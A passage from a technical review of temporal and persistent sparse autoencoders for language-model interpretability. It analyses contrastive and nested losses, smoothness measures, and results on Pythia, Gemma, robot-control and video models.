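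Part of the 0.11 gain on context comes from training on almost the same task as the probe's. Bhalla and colleagues take the last 20 tokens of each question for these comparisons, so the probe has to recognise tokens from the same short stretch of text, and training uses partners up to 24 tokens away. Accuracy on the subject of the question did not improve, which fits the earlier point that the loss rewards codes that identify a text, and that topic features appear only as far as they help with that. The table gives no error margins, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

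### The linear version

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a linear approximation might suit sparse, non-negative codes better than the softmax and be faster to optimise. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the current token of pair $i$ and the previous token of pair $j$. For one current token, the exact loss is

$$\ell_i = -s_{ii} + \log \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$$

Sparse codes from unrelated texts have few active features in common, so most of the similarities are close to 0, where $e^s \approx 1 + s$. The sum is then about $N + \sum_j s_{ij}$. Taking the factor $N$ out of the logarithm and using $\log(1+x) \approx x$ gives

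$$\ell_i \approx -s_{ii} + \log N + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_{ij}$$

Dropping the constant $\log N$ and averaging over the batch leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{lin} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ii} + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}$$

This is the average similarity of all combinations minus the average similarity of true pairs. The other direction of the softmax gives the same expression.

The printed derivation contains three slips. It starts with $e^{s_{ii}}$ instead of $s_{ii}$, counts the 1 in $1 + s_{ij}$ twice, and omits the sum over $i$ from the second term of the last formula. The double counting only adds a constant to the result, so it would not affect training.

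The approximation is very close for large batches. In the best case with 1,024 pairs, it gives 5.932 with the constant added back, and the exact value is 5.933. With 4 pairs, it gives 0.64, and the exact value is 0.74. So a T-SAE trained with large batches and no temperature minimises a loss close to the linear loss.

The linear form also makes it easier to see what the loss rewards. Scale every code to length 1, and let $\hat{z}_{t,k}$ be the scaled activation of feature $k$. The loss then becomes

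$$\mathcal{L}_{lin} = -\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{z}_{t,k},\, \hat{z}_{t-1,k})$$

where the covariance runs over the pairs in the batch. Minimising the loss maximises how strongly each feature's activation on one token goes with its activation on the next, added up over features. A feature that never changes has a covariance of 0 and contributes nothing. If a feature has a scaled activation of $a$ on both tokens in a fraction $q$ of the pairs, and 0 in the rest, its contribution is $a^2 q(1-q)$. This disappears when the feature is always on. Slow feature analysis uses its variance requirement for the same purpose.

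The linear loss also requires less computation. The double sum equals the dot product of two vectors, the sum of all the scaled current codes and the sum of all the scaled previous codes. A batch of 1,024 pairs would need about a thousand dot products instead of a million. But Bhalla and colleagues list the linear loss under future work and report no test of it. The robot-control and video studies described below both kept the softmax.

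### The cost of loading pairs

Training on a token requires keeping the previous token's activation in memory too. On Gemma-2-2B, each training example therefore takes 4,608 numbers, compared with 2,304 for a standard SAE. The printed loss has a reconstruction term only for the current token, so the previous token uses memory without adding a reconstruction example. Bhalla and colleagues list the extra memory as a limitation because it reduces the batch size that fits.

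With 1,024 pairs, the similarity table has only about a million entries, compared with about 16 million in the codes of the current tokens alone. Without a temperature, using fewer negatives also matters little, because the range of the loss is about 1 with either 512 or 1,024 pairs. A smaller batch may still make the gradients noisier.

Training time depends on how the examples are grouped. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) took about 30 minutes to train a standard SAE and 60 minutes when they computed a contrastive loss over whole clips. A version that loaded separate pairs took 25 minutes.

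### Robot control

The clearest failure of the loss so far is in robotics. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They trained SAEs on the hidden states of the tokens that the models turn into movements. Then they replaced those hidden states with the SAEs' reconstructions during simulated tasks and counted how often the robot succeeded. This test is demanding because it detects the loss of any information the model needs, even information that makes up little of the variance.

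One set of SAEs was trained with the T-SAE's contrastive loss at a weight of 1.0, and another set had the same design without this loss. Here, "adjacent" meant the same token position at two consecutive moments in the task.

| Model | Success without an SAE | Standard SAE | SAE with contrastive loss | Reconstruction error, standard → contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 71.5% | 0.018 → 0.026 |
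| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 0.008 → 0.015 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 35.1% | 0.002 → 0.108 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 46.2% | 0.072 → 0.342 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 0.010 → 0.008 |

The contrastive loss lowered success on all five models. On SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, reconstruction also became much worse, which could explain the failures even if consistency itself had no effect. Grant and colleagues note that they had less training data for OpenVLA-OFT. The other three models are more interesting because success fell even though the reconstruction error stayed below 3%, with a drop of more than half on X-VLA.

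Grant and colleagues looked for the reason in the codes of π0.5. Adjacent codes were already very similar without the contrastive loss, with an average cosine similarity of 0.857. The overlap between their active features (the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either) was 0.61 to 0.71. With 64 active features per code, adjacent codes therefore shared about 48 to 53 features, compared with 14 to 20 for random pairs. Since most active features already persisted from one token to the next, the loss raised the similarity to 0.997 mainly by giving the shared features nearly the same relative activations in both codes.

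This is expected, because the formula constantly pulls neighbours together. Grant and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which is equivalent to no temperature scaling, and batches of 512, for which the loss per direction can only fall from 6.24 to 5.24. On π0.5 it ended at 5.26. The neighbours were already easy to match at a similarity of 0.857, but the loss kept rewarding further agreement until almost no difference remained.

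In their view, the model had used the lost differences to identify which phase of the task it was in, such as approaching an object or letting it go. The results for π0.5 fit this explanation. The contrastive loss lowered success from 70.3% to 46.7% on a set of longer tasks, but by only 2 to 7 percentage points on three sets of shorter tasks. Long tasks have more phases, but they also give small errors more time to build up, which could also explain the larger drop. Training a probe for the phase of the task on both kinds of code would test the explanation more directly.

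Grant and colleagues recommend avoiding the loss for such models, but they didn't vary its weight, and they acknowledge that a lower weight might work. The results for π0.5 suggest that the weight of 1.0 was far too high. The rise in similarity from 0.857 to 0.997 lowered the contrastive loss by about 0.14 in each direction, while the reconstruction error rose by only 0.008. If training measured the error on that scale, trading accuracy for consistency reduced the SAE's total loss.

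Grant and colleagues also applied the contrastive loss to the whole code, while a T-SAE exempts four fifths of its dictionary. Fast information that the high-level features lose can therefore still reach the reconstruction through the low-level ones, so the failure on robots doesn't show that a T-SAE loses anything important in text. But high reconstruction scores don't rule out such a loss, as the X-VLA results show, and Bhalla and colleagues report no test in which a language model has to predict text from the T-SAE's reconstructions.

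### Video

Dokme and Vishwanath varied the strength of the loss. They worked mainly with DINOv2, an image model, and ran it on 16 frames from each video clip. The model produces a hidden state for each of 256 patches in a frame, and the contrastive loss paired hidden states from the same patch position in consecutive frames. They measured consistency by correlating each feature's activation with its activation one frame later and averaging over features. They also trained a probe to recognise the action in the clip.

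| | Variance explained | Correlation between frames | Action recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hidden states | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive loss and Matryoshka, weight 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Contrastive loss and Matryoshka, temperature 0.2 | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The standard SAE lost more than a third of the hidden states' consistency. The T-SAE addresses the same problem in text. The contrastive loss recovered some of the consistency, and the last setting in the table was more consistent than the original hidden states. But that setting explained 0.281 of the variance, compared with 0.454 for the standard SAE.

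Across 29 configurations, Dokme and Vishwanath found a smooth trade-off between reconstruction and consistency. Changing the loss weight or the temperature shifted the SAE's balance between the two. The mildest variant in their main comparison paired each patch with the next in reading order, so most pairs were neighbours within a frame. It explained 0.418 of the variance and had a correlation between frames of 0.306, but its accuracy on actions was 18.3%, below that of the standard SAE.

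The consistency the SAE learned was more useful than smoothing added afterwards. When Dokme and Vishwanath took a running average of the standard SAE's activations, accuracy on actions fell to between 7% and 8%. Their figures hardly support their claim that this smoothing improves consistency, since the correlation was 0.277 without smoothing and 0.280 and 0.210 in the two smoothed versions.

The size of the trade-off between reconstruction and consistency probably doesn't carry over to text. The video SAEs explained less than half of the variance even without a contrastive loss, and a patch position can show a different object from one frame to the next when the camera moves. On text, the T-SAE explained 0.94 of the variance on Pythia-160m and 0.75 on Gemma-2-2B, each only 0.01 less than a plain BatchTopK SAE. Bhalla and colleagues did not publish results for a range of loss weights, so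 it isn't known how quickly reconstruction on text would worsen if the weight were raised to get more consistency.

The effect in video also depended heavily on the layer. At the last layer of DINOv2, the contrastive loss improved action recognition, but at layer 7 it reduced accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. The main T-SAE experiments used one layer of each language model, layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

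## The fixed division into high-level and low-level features

The T-SAE applies its contrastive loss to only part of the dictionary, and that part is fixed before training. Bhalla and colleagues chose the first 20%, about 3,300 of some 16,000 features. These high-level features start with random weights like all the others. They become different because two loss terms apply specifically to them, the contrastive loss and a term that trains them to reconstruct the hidden state without the rest of the dictionary.

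### Reconstruction with part of the dictionary

This extra reconstruction loss comes from the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to reduce absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one. In a 300-feature SAE trained on a small model of children's stories, they found a feature that fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily". In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature for that name had replaced it. This uses one fewer active feature, but anyone using the general feature to find female characters would miss Lily.

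A Matryoshka SAE has several nested groups of features, each containing the one before. Every group has to reconstruct the hidden state by itself, and the losses are added up. If the Lily feature is outside the smallest group, a gap in the general feature leaves that group with a large error on "Lily". Bussmann and colleagues used five groups, the smallest with 2,048 features and the largest with all 65,536. A T-SAE has only two, the high-level features and the whole dictionary:

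$$\mathcal{L}_{matr} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{H} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_t^{H}$ is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone, and $\hat{x}_t$ is the reconstruction from all features. The low-level features affect only the second term, so they learn mainly what the high-level ones leave out.

In the code that Bussmann and colleagues published, BatchTopK chooses the active features from the whole dictionary before the loss separates them into groups. The groups therefore share one limit on the number of active features, and most of the active features come from the smallest group. In one SAE with 36,864 features, the first 2,304 accounted for 22 of the 32 features active on an average token.

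The photosynthesis example, with topic $p$, words $u$ and $v$, and blended features $a$ and $b$, shows how the parts of the loss interact. Suppose two features can be active per token and the batch has three other, unrelated pairs.

| Arrangement | Error, high-level features alone | Error, all features | Contrastive loss, both directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, $u$ and $v$ all high-level | 0 | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
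| $p$ high-level, $u$ and $v$ low-level | 1 | 0 | 1.49 | 2.49 |
| $a$ and $b$ high-level | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| $a$ and $b$ low-level | 10 | 0 | 2.77 | 12.77 |

The second row is the arrangement that Bhalla and colleagues want, with the topic in one group and the words in the other. It has a lower loss than either blended arrangement, but putting everything in the high-level group gives the lowest loss. Word features end up in the low-level group only because the high-level group is too small to hold them all. Changing the size of the high-level group should therefore change how features are divided between the two groups.

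### Two assumptions about hidden states

Bhalla and colleagues derive this design from a simple model of how people produce language. A speaker chooses each word using high-level variables $h_t$, such as meaning and intent, and low-level variables $l_t$, such as grammatical gender. They treat the language model's hidden state as an invertible function of the two, $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$. They assume that $h_t$ is nearly the same for any two tokens in a sequence, which justifies the contrastive loss. They also assume that $h_t$ alone determines the hidden state up to an error of $\epsilon$, which justifies training the high-level features to reconstruct it.

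Taken literally, the assumptions are hard to reconcile. If two tokens have the same $h$, then $g(h, 0)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of both hidden states, so the hidden states can't be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A small $\epsilon$ would therefore mean that hidden states hardly change within a text, which is false. It is more plausible that steady content explains much of the hidden state and word-specific content explains the rest. Lubana and colleagues found about half of the signal in the slowest tenth of the frequency range, which supports a weak version of this claim.

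The contrastive loss discourages high-level features for meaning that changes every few words, such as which character is acting or whether a clause is ironic, however important that meaning is to the text. A change of topic every hundred tokens does little harm, because it affects only one adjacent pair in a hundred. A steady grammatical property, such as the past tense in a novel, also satisfies the loss, even though it is low-level. The high-level group would therefore contain steady features of all kinds and miss some of the meaning.

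If steady content explains only a little of the hidden state, the reconstruction loss works against the contrastive loss. Suppose the proportions in the example are reversed, so that the hidden state of "plants" is $p + 3u$ instead of $3p + u$. The total loss is then 10.49 with the topic in the high-level group and the words in the low-level one, and swapping the groups lowers it to 3.77. When capacity is limited, the topic is left out. This matters for properties such as a writer's intent, which may be steady and important but contribute little to the variance.

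The high-level features probably include some of both kinds of content. Bhalla and colleagues find that part-of-speech information is spread about equally across the two groups, which they attribute to the nested reconstruction.

### The size of the high-level group

Bhalla and colleagues tested two other divisions on Pythia-160m. The table shows differences from the normal 20:80 T-SAE. The last three rows come from the five-feature probes on exam questions described earlier.

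| | 10:90 division | 50:50 division |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Fraction of features alive | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| High-level smoothness score (lower is smoother) | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Semantics (subject of the question) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Context (which question) | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Syntax (part of speech) | +0.01 | −0.08 |

Making half of the dictionary high-level improved the recognition of individual questions and reduced the recognition of parts of speech. Drawing the contrastive partner from further back in the text had a similar effect. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on how the dictionary is divided, and are not a neutral inventory of the model's concepts.

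However, halving the high-level group hardly changed the probe results, although by the same logic it should have lowered the context score. A probe limited to five features also measures how concentrated the information is, so part-of-speech information in the 50:50 version may have spread over more features rather than disappeared. The results can't identify a best size because they cover only three divisions and one model, and have no error margins.

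In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe a further problem with small groups of features. An SAE with too few features for the concepts in its data mixes correlated concepts together. They trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data with two concepts, where the second could occur only together with the first and did so 20% of the time. The SAE should have learned only the first concept, but it learned a mixture in which the second concept's component was about a quarter as large as the first's, because this lowers the squared error. A high-level feature for plant biology could pick up some of the word "plants" in the same way.

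To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old directions shifted along the new ones. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they found much more hedging in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than in larger ones. The T-SAE's high-level group on that layer has about 3,300 features. They measured separate SAEs, but they argue that the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE behave like narrow SAEs and have the same problem. Nested training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging.

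### The smoothness score

To test whether the high-level features are in fact steadier, Bhalla and colleagues use the smoothness score mentioned earlier. For a text in which $n'$ features fire at least once, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n'} \sum_{i=1}^{n'} \max_t \frac{|f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1})|}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert}$$

averaged over many texts. A lower score means smoother features.

The score depends on how strongly features activate. Suppose the hidden state changes by 20 at every step and a topic feature has activations of 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0. Its largest jump is 4, so it scores 0.20. Doubling its encoder weights and bias and halving its decoder direction leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged, but doubles its activations and raises its score to 0.40. Many SAEs rule out this particular change by fixing the length of the decoder directions, though their features can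 still differ in strength. A weak feature that alternates between 0 and 1 from one token to the next would score 0.05, which is better than the steady topic feature's 0.20.

Longer texts also tend to score higher, because the maximum is taken over more tokens. The score is therefore most useful for comparing SAEs trained and evaluated in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues make this comparison with a Matryoshka SAE that has the same 20:80 division but no contrastive loss. The table also includes the T-SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained to compare with their own method.

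| | High-level | Low-level | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Matryoshka SAE | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, T-SAE | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, T-SAE retrained by Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka SAE | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemma, T-SAE | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, T-SAE retrained by Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

In the original experiments, the division alone didn't make the high-level features smoother. On Gemma, the Matryoshka SAE's high-level features were rougher than its low-level features, and the contrastive loss made them the smoother group. But the low-level features also became rougher, so the score for the whole dictionary barely changed. The contrastive loss seems to separate smooth and rough activity into different groups without reducing overall roughness.

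Bhalla and colleagues ran three further checks. Each is a ratio that compares fast and slow variation within a feature, so rescaling the feature doesn't affect it. Lower values again mean smoother features. The Fourier check divides the power in the upper half of the frequency range by the power in the lower half. The wavelet check repeatedly averages neighbouring values and compares the differences this removes with the averages that remain. The multiscale check compares a feature's variance before and after smoothing over eight tokens. The high-level and low-level smoothness scores printed alongside these checks match those for Gemma.

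| | T-SAE, high-level | T-SAE, low-level | Matryoshka, high-level | Matryoshka, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Wavelet | 3.85 | 13.96 | 7.94 | 9.17 |
| Multiscale | 3.17 | 8.21 | 5.87 | 4.99 |

The wavelet and multiscale results are better evidence for the T-SAE than the smoothness score is, because differences in how strongly features activate can't explain them. If the multiscale value is the original variance divided by the smoothed variance, a feature whose activations on different tokens are unrelated would score about 8. The T-SAE's low-level features score close to that, and its high-level features score far below it.

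However, the Matryoshka SAE, which has no contrastive loss, separates the groups almost as well on the Fourier check. This check may be too coarse. It splits the frequency range in the middle, at a cycle of about four tokens, so a feature that varies over five tokens falls in the same half as one that varies over fifty.

### The retrained T-SAE

Luo and colleagues reproduced the original scores on Gemma to two decimal places, but on Pythia they found the opposite order, with high-level features rougher than low-level ones. The difference is much larger than their reported margin of 0.01.

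They weighted the high-level reconstruction loss at 0.2 and the full reconstruction loss at 0.8, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' published formula gives them equal weight. This may not have been a change, since the released code may differ from the formula. Bussmann and colleagues tested the same kind of weighting in Matryoshka SAEs, making each weight proportional to the number of features a group adds. The model's predictions from the reconstructions improved, but absorption got worse, and the results moved towards those of a plain BatchTopK SAE. Chanin and colleagues found that a milder reduction, with each group weighted at about three quarters of the next larger one, improved several measures on Gemma.

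The weights can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues used the same ones on Gemma, where the scores matched. Lower weights on reconstruction should also give the contrastive loss relatively more influence and so make high-level codes more consistent. The weights could still have raised the smoothness score by making the high-level activations larger, since the contrastive loss ignores the size of a code. The scale of the hidden states differs between models, so the same settings could have this effect on Pythia but not on Gemma.

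The low-level score fell while the high-level score doubled. The evaluation texts may also have differed in length, but that would have moved both scores in the same direction.

The two labels may simply have been swapped for Pythia. The retrained scores of 0.18 and 0.11 would then be 0.11 and 0.18, close to the original 0.09 and 0.17. The score for all features allows a rough check, because it is an average over the active features of both groups and can be used to estimate the share that were high-level. That share is about 63% for the original Pythia T-SAE. For the retrained one, it is 29% with the labels as printed and 71% if they are swapped. The swapped share is closer to the original, but this is weak evidence, because the lower weight on high-level reconstruction could also have reduced the share of high-level features.

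Luo and colleagues also measured each group's empirical persistence, which is how long the hidden state stays aligned with a feature's direction after the feature fires. This measure did not clearly separate the groups. The result is compatible with the smoothness scores on Gemma, because a blended feature such as $a$ can have abrupt activations and a persistent direction. But if the low-level features contained only what was left after steady content was removed, their directions should persist less than those of the high-level features. The result therefore suggests that much steady content remains in the low-level group, or that the high-level group contains a lot of word-specific content.

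Until someone repeats the Pythia experiment with both sets of weights and several random seeds, users should measure the smoothness of each T-SAE they train, preferably with the wavelet or multiscale check.

### Costs in reconstruction, live features and absorption

The two sets of experiments also give different results for the T-SAE's drawbacks. The first number in each cell is from Bhalla and colleagues, and the second is from Luo and colleagues.

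| | FVE | Fraction of features alive |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.91 |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.96 |
| Pythia, T-SAE | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.92 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.87 |
| Gemma, T-SAE | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.75 |

Reconstruction is slightly worse in both, by 0.01 to 0.03 compared with BatchTopK. The number of live features is a bigger concern. Bhalla and colleagues found more live features in the T-SAE than in the BatchTopK SAE, but Luo and colleagues found that the T-SAE had the fewest of the three, with a quarter of its dictionary inactive on Gemma.

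How Luo and colleagues matched the training budgets may explain some of this. They trained every SAE on about 500 million tokens, counting tokens rather than pairs. The published T-SAE loss reconstructs only the current token of each pair. If their implementation does the same, the T-SAE had half as many reconstruction examples as the others, so its rare features had fewer opportunities to become useful.

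Bhalla and colleagues measured absorption with a standard test based on the first letters of words. They trained a probe on the hidden states to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, such as L, and found the SAE features that represent this property. They then counted how often those features failed to fire on such a token while a feature for the specific token fired instead. The average absorption fraction was 0.24 for the T-SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE, with a spread of 0.16 for both.

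The same test counts split features, which are features that together represent one letter. Bhalla and colleagues write that the T-SAE has fewer than the Matryoshka SAE, but their table shows that it has more, 2.19 compared with 1.96. The spreads are 1.74 and 1.18, so the test seems to show no clear difference on either measure.

Both SAEs do much worse than the five-group Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, which had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. That SAE was four times as large and had twice as many active features per token, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The number of groups probably matters too, since Bussmann and colleagues found more absorption with three groups than with five. Nested training protects a general feature only from specific features outside its group. In a T-SAE, "starts with L" changes from word to word, so the contrastive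 loss tends to keep it out of the high-level group. It is then in the low-level group with the feature for "Lily", and nothing in the loss prevents the "Lily" feature from absorbing it.

The first-letter test is therefore a poor measure of what the T-SAE is meant to do. A more relevant test would check whether high-level topic features fail to activate in cases where more specific features activate instead. Bhalla and colleagues do not report such a test.

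### What a preset division offers

The main advantage of a preset division is convenience. A user who wants the steady features can take the first fifth of the dictionary without needing labelled data or computing a ranking. The same positions have the same role in every T-SAE with this division, so it is easy to compare the groups across models or leave one out.

The labels are less reliable for individual features. Bhalla and colleagues list the T-SAE features they used for steering on Gemma. If the feature numbers printed there follow the order of the dictionary, most of these features are high-level, but seven are low-level, including those described as "psychological concepts", "vaccines" and "metastasis and related disease concepts". The high-level group includes a feature for "words related to Colorado or colon", which seems to respond more to spelling than to meaning. Automatic descriptions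 can be wrong, and the "vaccines" feature may just detect the word "vaccine". Still, searching only the high-level group for medical concepts would miss features that Bhalla and colleagues used for steering.

The 20% share isn't based on the data. If a text collection has more steady concepts than the high-level group has room for, the rest go to the low-level group, where nothing rewards consistency. If it has fewer, word-specific features fill the remaining places. With a fixed percentage, quadrupling the dictionary size also quadruples the number of high-level features, even though the number of topics in the text stays the same.

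The exact group boundaries seem to matter little in Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues got similar results, with slightly lower scores on some tests, when they drew the group sizes at random during training. This finding may not carry over to the T-SAE, because its boundary also determines which features receive the contrastive loss.

Two levels are also a coarse division, because how long a feature lasts varies by degrees. A feature that lasts for one sentence and another that lasts for a whole book belong in the same group, and a user can't tell them apart by position. Bhalla and colleagues suggest separate levels for books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens, which would need more memory and computation. Someone would still have to choose the number of features in each level, whereas the Persistent SAE learns a separate persistence coefficient for every feature.

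## Learning how long each feature persists

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE gives each feature a memory of its own activations, and the reconstruction loss alone determines how quickly that memory fades. The model has no high-level group or contrastive loss.

The encoder is that of a BatchTopK SAE. It turns the hidden state of token $t$ into activations $a_j^{(t)}$, about 20 of which are above zero. In a standard SAE, the decoder would use these activations directly. In a Persistent SAE, each feature first mixes its activation into a running state $h_j^{(t)}$:

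$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder then reconstructs the hidden state from these feature states, $\hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{dec}\,h^{(t)} + b_{dec}$. When a feature's persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ is close to 0, its state follows the current activation, and when $\lambda_j$ is close to 1, the state changes slowly and reflects many earlier tokens. A long memory doesn't in itself make the state larger, because a feature that stays at an activation of 4 ends up with a state of 4 whatever its coefficient.

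All states start at zero at the beginning of a training sequence. The SAE learns each coefficient as $\lambda_j = 0.999\,\sigma(l_j)$, where $l_j$ can be any number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The cap of 0.999 ensures that the influence of past activations always fades. If a coefficient were exactly 1, new activations would have no effect and the feature would stay at zero. The coefficients add only 16,384 parameters to an SAE that has 25.2 million on Pythia-160M and 75.5 million on Gemma-2-2B.

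Training requires consecutive tokens. Each step uses eight sequences of 256 tokens, whereas a standard SAE gets about 2,000 shuffled tokens from many texts. Bricken and colleagues listed using too many tokens from each context as a likely cause of dead features, but doing so doesn't seem to have done much harm here. In an earlier version of their paper, Luo and colleagues reported that 96% of the Persistent SAE's features were alive on Pythia and 91% on Gemma.

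### A single activation

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on all the others. The table shows its state for three coefficients. The half-life, $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$, is the number of tokens it takes for the state to fall by half without new activations.

| $\lambda$ | Half-life in tokens | State on the token | 1 token later | 10 tokens later | 100 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
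| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.000 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.349 | 0.000 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

In a long enough text, the states in each row add up to 10. The coefficient only determines how many tokens that total is spread over, so a feature with a long memory responds weakly to any single activation. At the cap, a constant activation of 10 for 255 tokens would bring the state to only 2.3, so the feature would still respond weakly at the end of a training sequence.

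Among the Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list as examples, the highest coefficient is 0.918, for a feature described as "terms related to cosmology and advanced scientific concepts". The dictionary may contain slower features that they don't list. This feature's state has a half-life of about 8 tokens, and only 0.02% of it remains after 100 tokens. If the state stays high through a long article on cosmology, the encoder must be repeatedly activating the feature. The same applies if a feature like this one retains something for hundreds of tokens in the prompt-injection tests covered later.

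### Why the loss can favour a high or a low coefficient

Carrying a state forward reduces the error when the same content is still in the hidden state and increases it when the content has gone. For example, a topic might contribute 3 units along a feature's direction on every token, while the sparsity limit lets the feature activate only on every fourth token. A word might instead contribute 3 units on one token and nothing afterwards. For each coefficient, the table gives the lowest squared error possible if the encoder can choose the size of the activations.

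| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting topic, error per token | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.12 |
| Single word, total error | 0 | 0.09 | 7.29 |

A coefficient of 0.9 suits the topic feature, and 0 suits the word feature. At 0.9, the topic feature activates at about 12 on every fourth token, and its state stays between 2.5 and 3.5. For the word feature, the lowest possible error is $9\lambda^2$, because any contribution the state makes on the right token partly carries over to later tokens.

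The SAE needs a memory for the topic only because of the sparsity limit. If the topic's feature could activate on every token, a coefficient of 0 would also give an error of 0. The encoder can usually detect the topic again in the current hidden state. A high coefficient helps when it frees activations for other features, or when the encoder misses the topic on some tokens. A learned coefficient therefore does not directly measure how long the language model retains a piece of information.

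### The coefficients that training finds

Most of the learned coefficients are low. On Pythia-160M, the median is about 0.13 and 95% are below roughly 0.45, so nearly all features lose more than half of their state by the next token.

This distribution hardly depends on the starting values. Luo and colleagues trained the Pythia SAE with all coefficients starting at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and with two kinds of random start. The medians ended between 0.134 and 0.142, and the means between 0.162 and 0.182. The same concepts may not get slow features in each run, since SAE dictionaries vary a lot with the random seed, but Luo and colleagues don't report whether they do.

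The few slow features seem to account for a large share of the total activation. In the earlier version of the paper, the carried term $\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}$ supplied about 50% of the total state on Pythia and 65 to 70% on Gemma. Apart from the start of each sequence, this share equals the average coefficient $\lambda_j$ weighted by each feature's total activation. A weighted average of 0.5 is above the 95th percentile of the coefficients, so slow features must have much more total activation than typical ones.

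The examples for Pythia don't quite fit these percentiles. Luo and colleagues define slow features as the 1% with the highest coefficients and list five from this group, with coefficients from 0.369 to 0.703. Three of the five are below 0.4, which would put them outside even the top 5% of the distributions reported elsewhere in the paper. The examples may come from a different training run.

#### Shared coefficients

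Another test made groups of features share a coefficient. The groups were blocks of the dictionary chosen by position, regardless of meaning. A single coefficient for the whole dictionary settled at about 0.04 during training. With ten or more coefficients, the median was about 0.13. The 95th percentile was about 0.18 with 100 coefficients and 0.44 with one per feature.

It isn't clear why going from one group to ten should triple the typical coefficient, since each of the ten groups still contains about 1,600 arbitrary features. The wider spread with more coefficients is easier to explain, because a slow feature no longer has to share its coefficient with many fast ones. The features of one group could all have specialised in lasting content, as the T-SAE's high-level features are supposed to do, but training for reconstruction alone produced little sign of this. The test shows that separate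 coefficients produce more varied timescales, but Luo and colleagues give no reconstruction scores for the shared versions, so it is unknown whether separate coefficients also improve reconstruction.

#### Sequence length and model size

Training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median coefficient by about 0.03, to 0.151, and the 95th percentile by about 0.11, to 0.502. Luo and colleagues call this stable, which is reasonable for the dictionary as a whole, but the increase at the upper end matters more for the slow features. The published percentiles do not extend into the top 1%.

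The coefficients also tend to be higher for larger language models. The median rises from 0.125 for Pythia-160M to 0.338 for Pythia-12B, and across ten models from three families the rank correlation between size and median is 0.93. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to follow long contexts. The sparsity limit could also explain the trend. All ten SAEs had 16,384 features and about 20 new activations per token, but larger models have longer hidden states with more to describe. The limit is therefore tighter for larger models, and carrying a state forward helps more. Raising the number of activations along with model size would help separate the two explanations.

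#### Agreement with empirical persistence

To check whether the coefficients correspond to anything in the hidden states, Luo and colleagues sorted the features into five equal groups by coefficient and computed each group's empirical persistence. Groups with higher coefficients had higher persistence on both models, at short and long lags. The T-SAE's two preset groups were not as clearly separated.

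This is good evidence for the ranking because the measure uses hidden states, not the SAE's own memory. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because the decoder directions and the coefficients were trained together, which pushes features with a long memory toward directions that persist.

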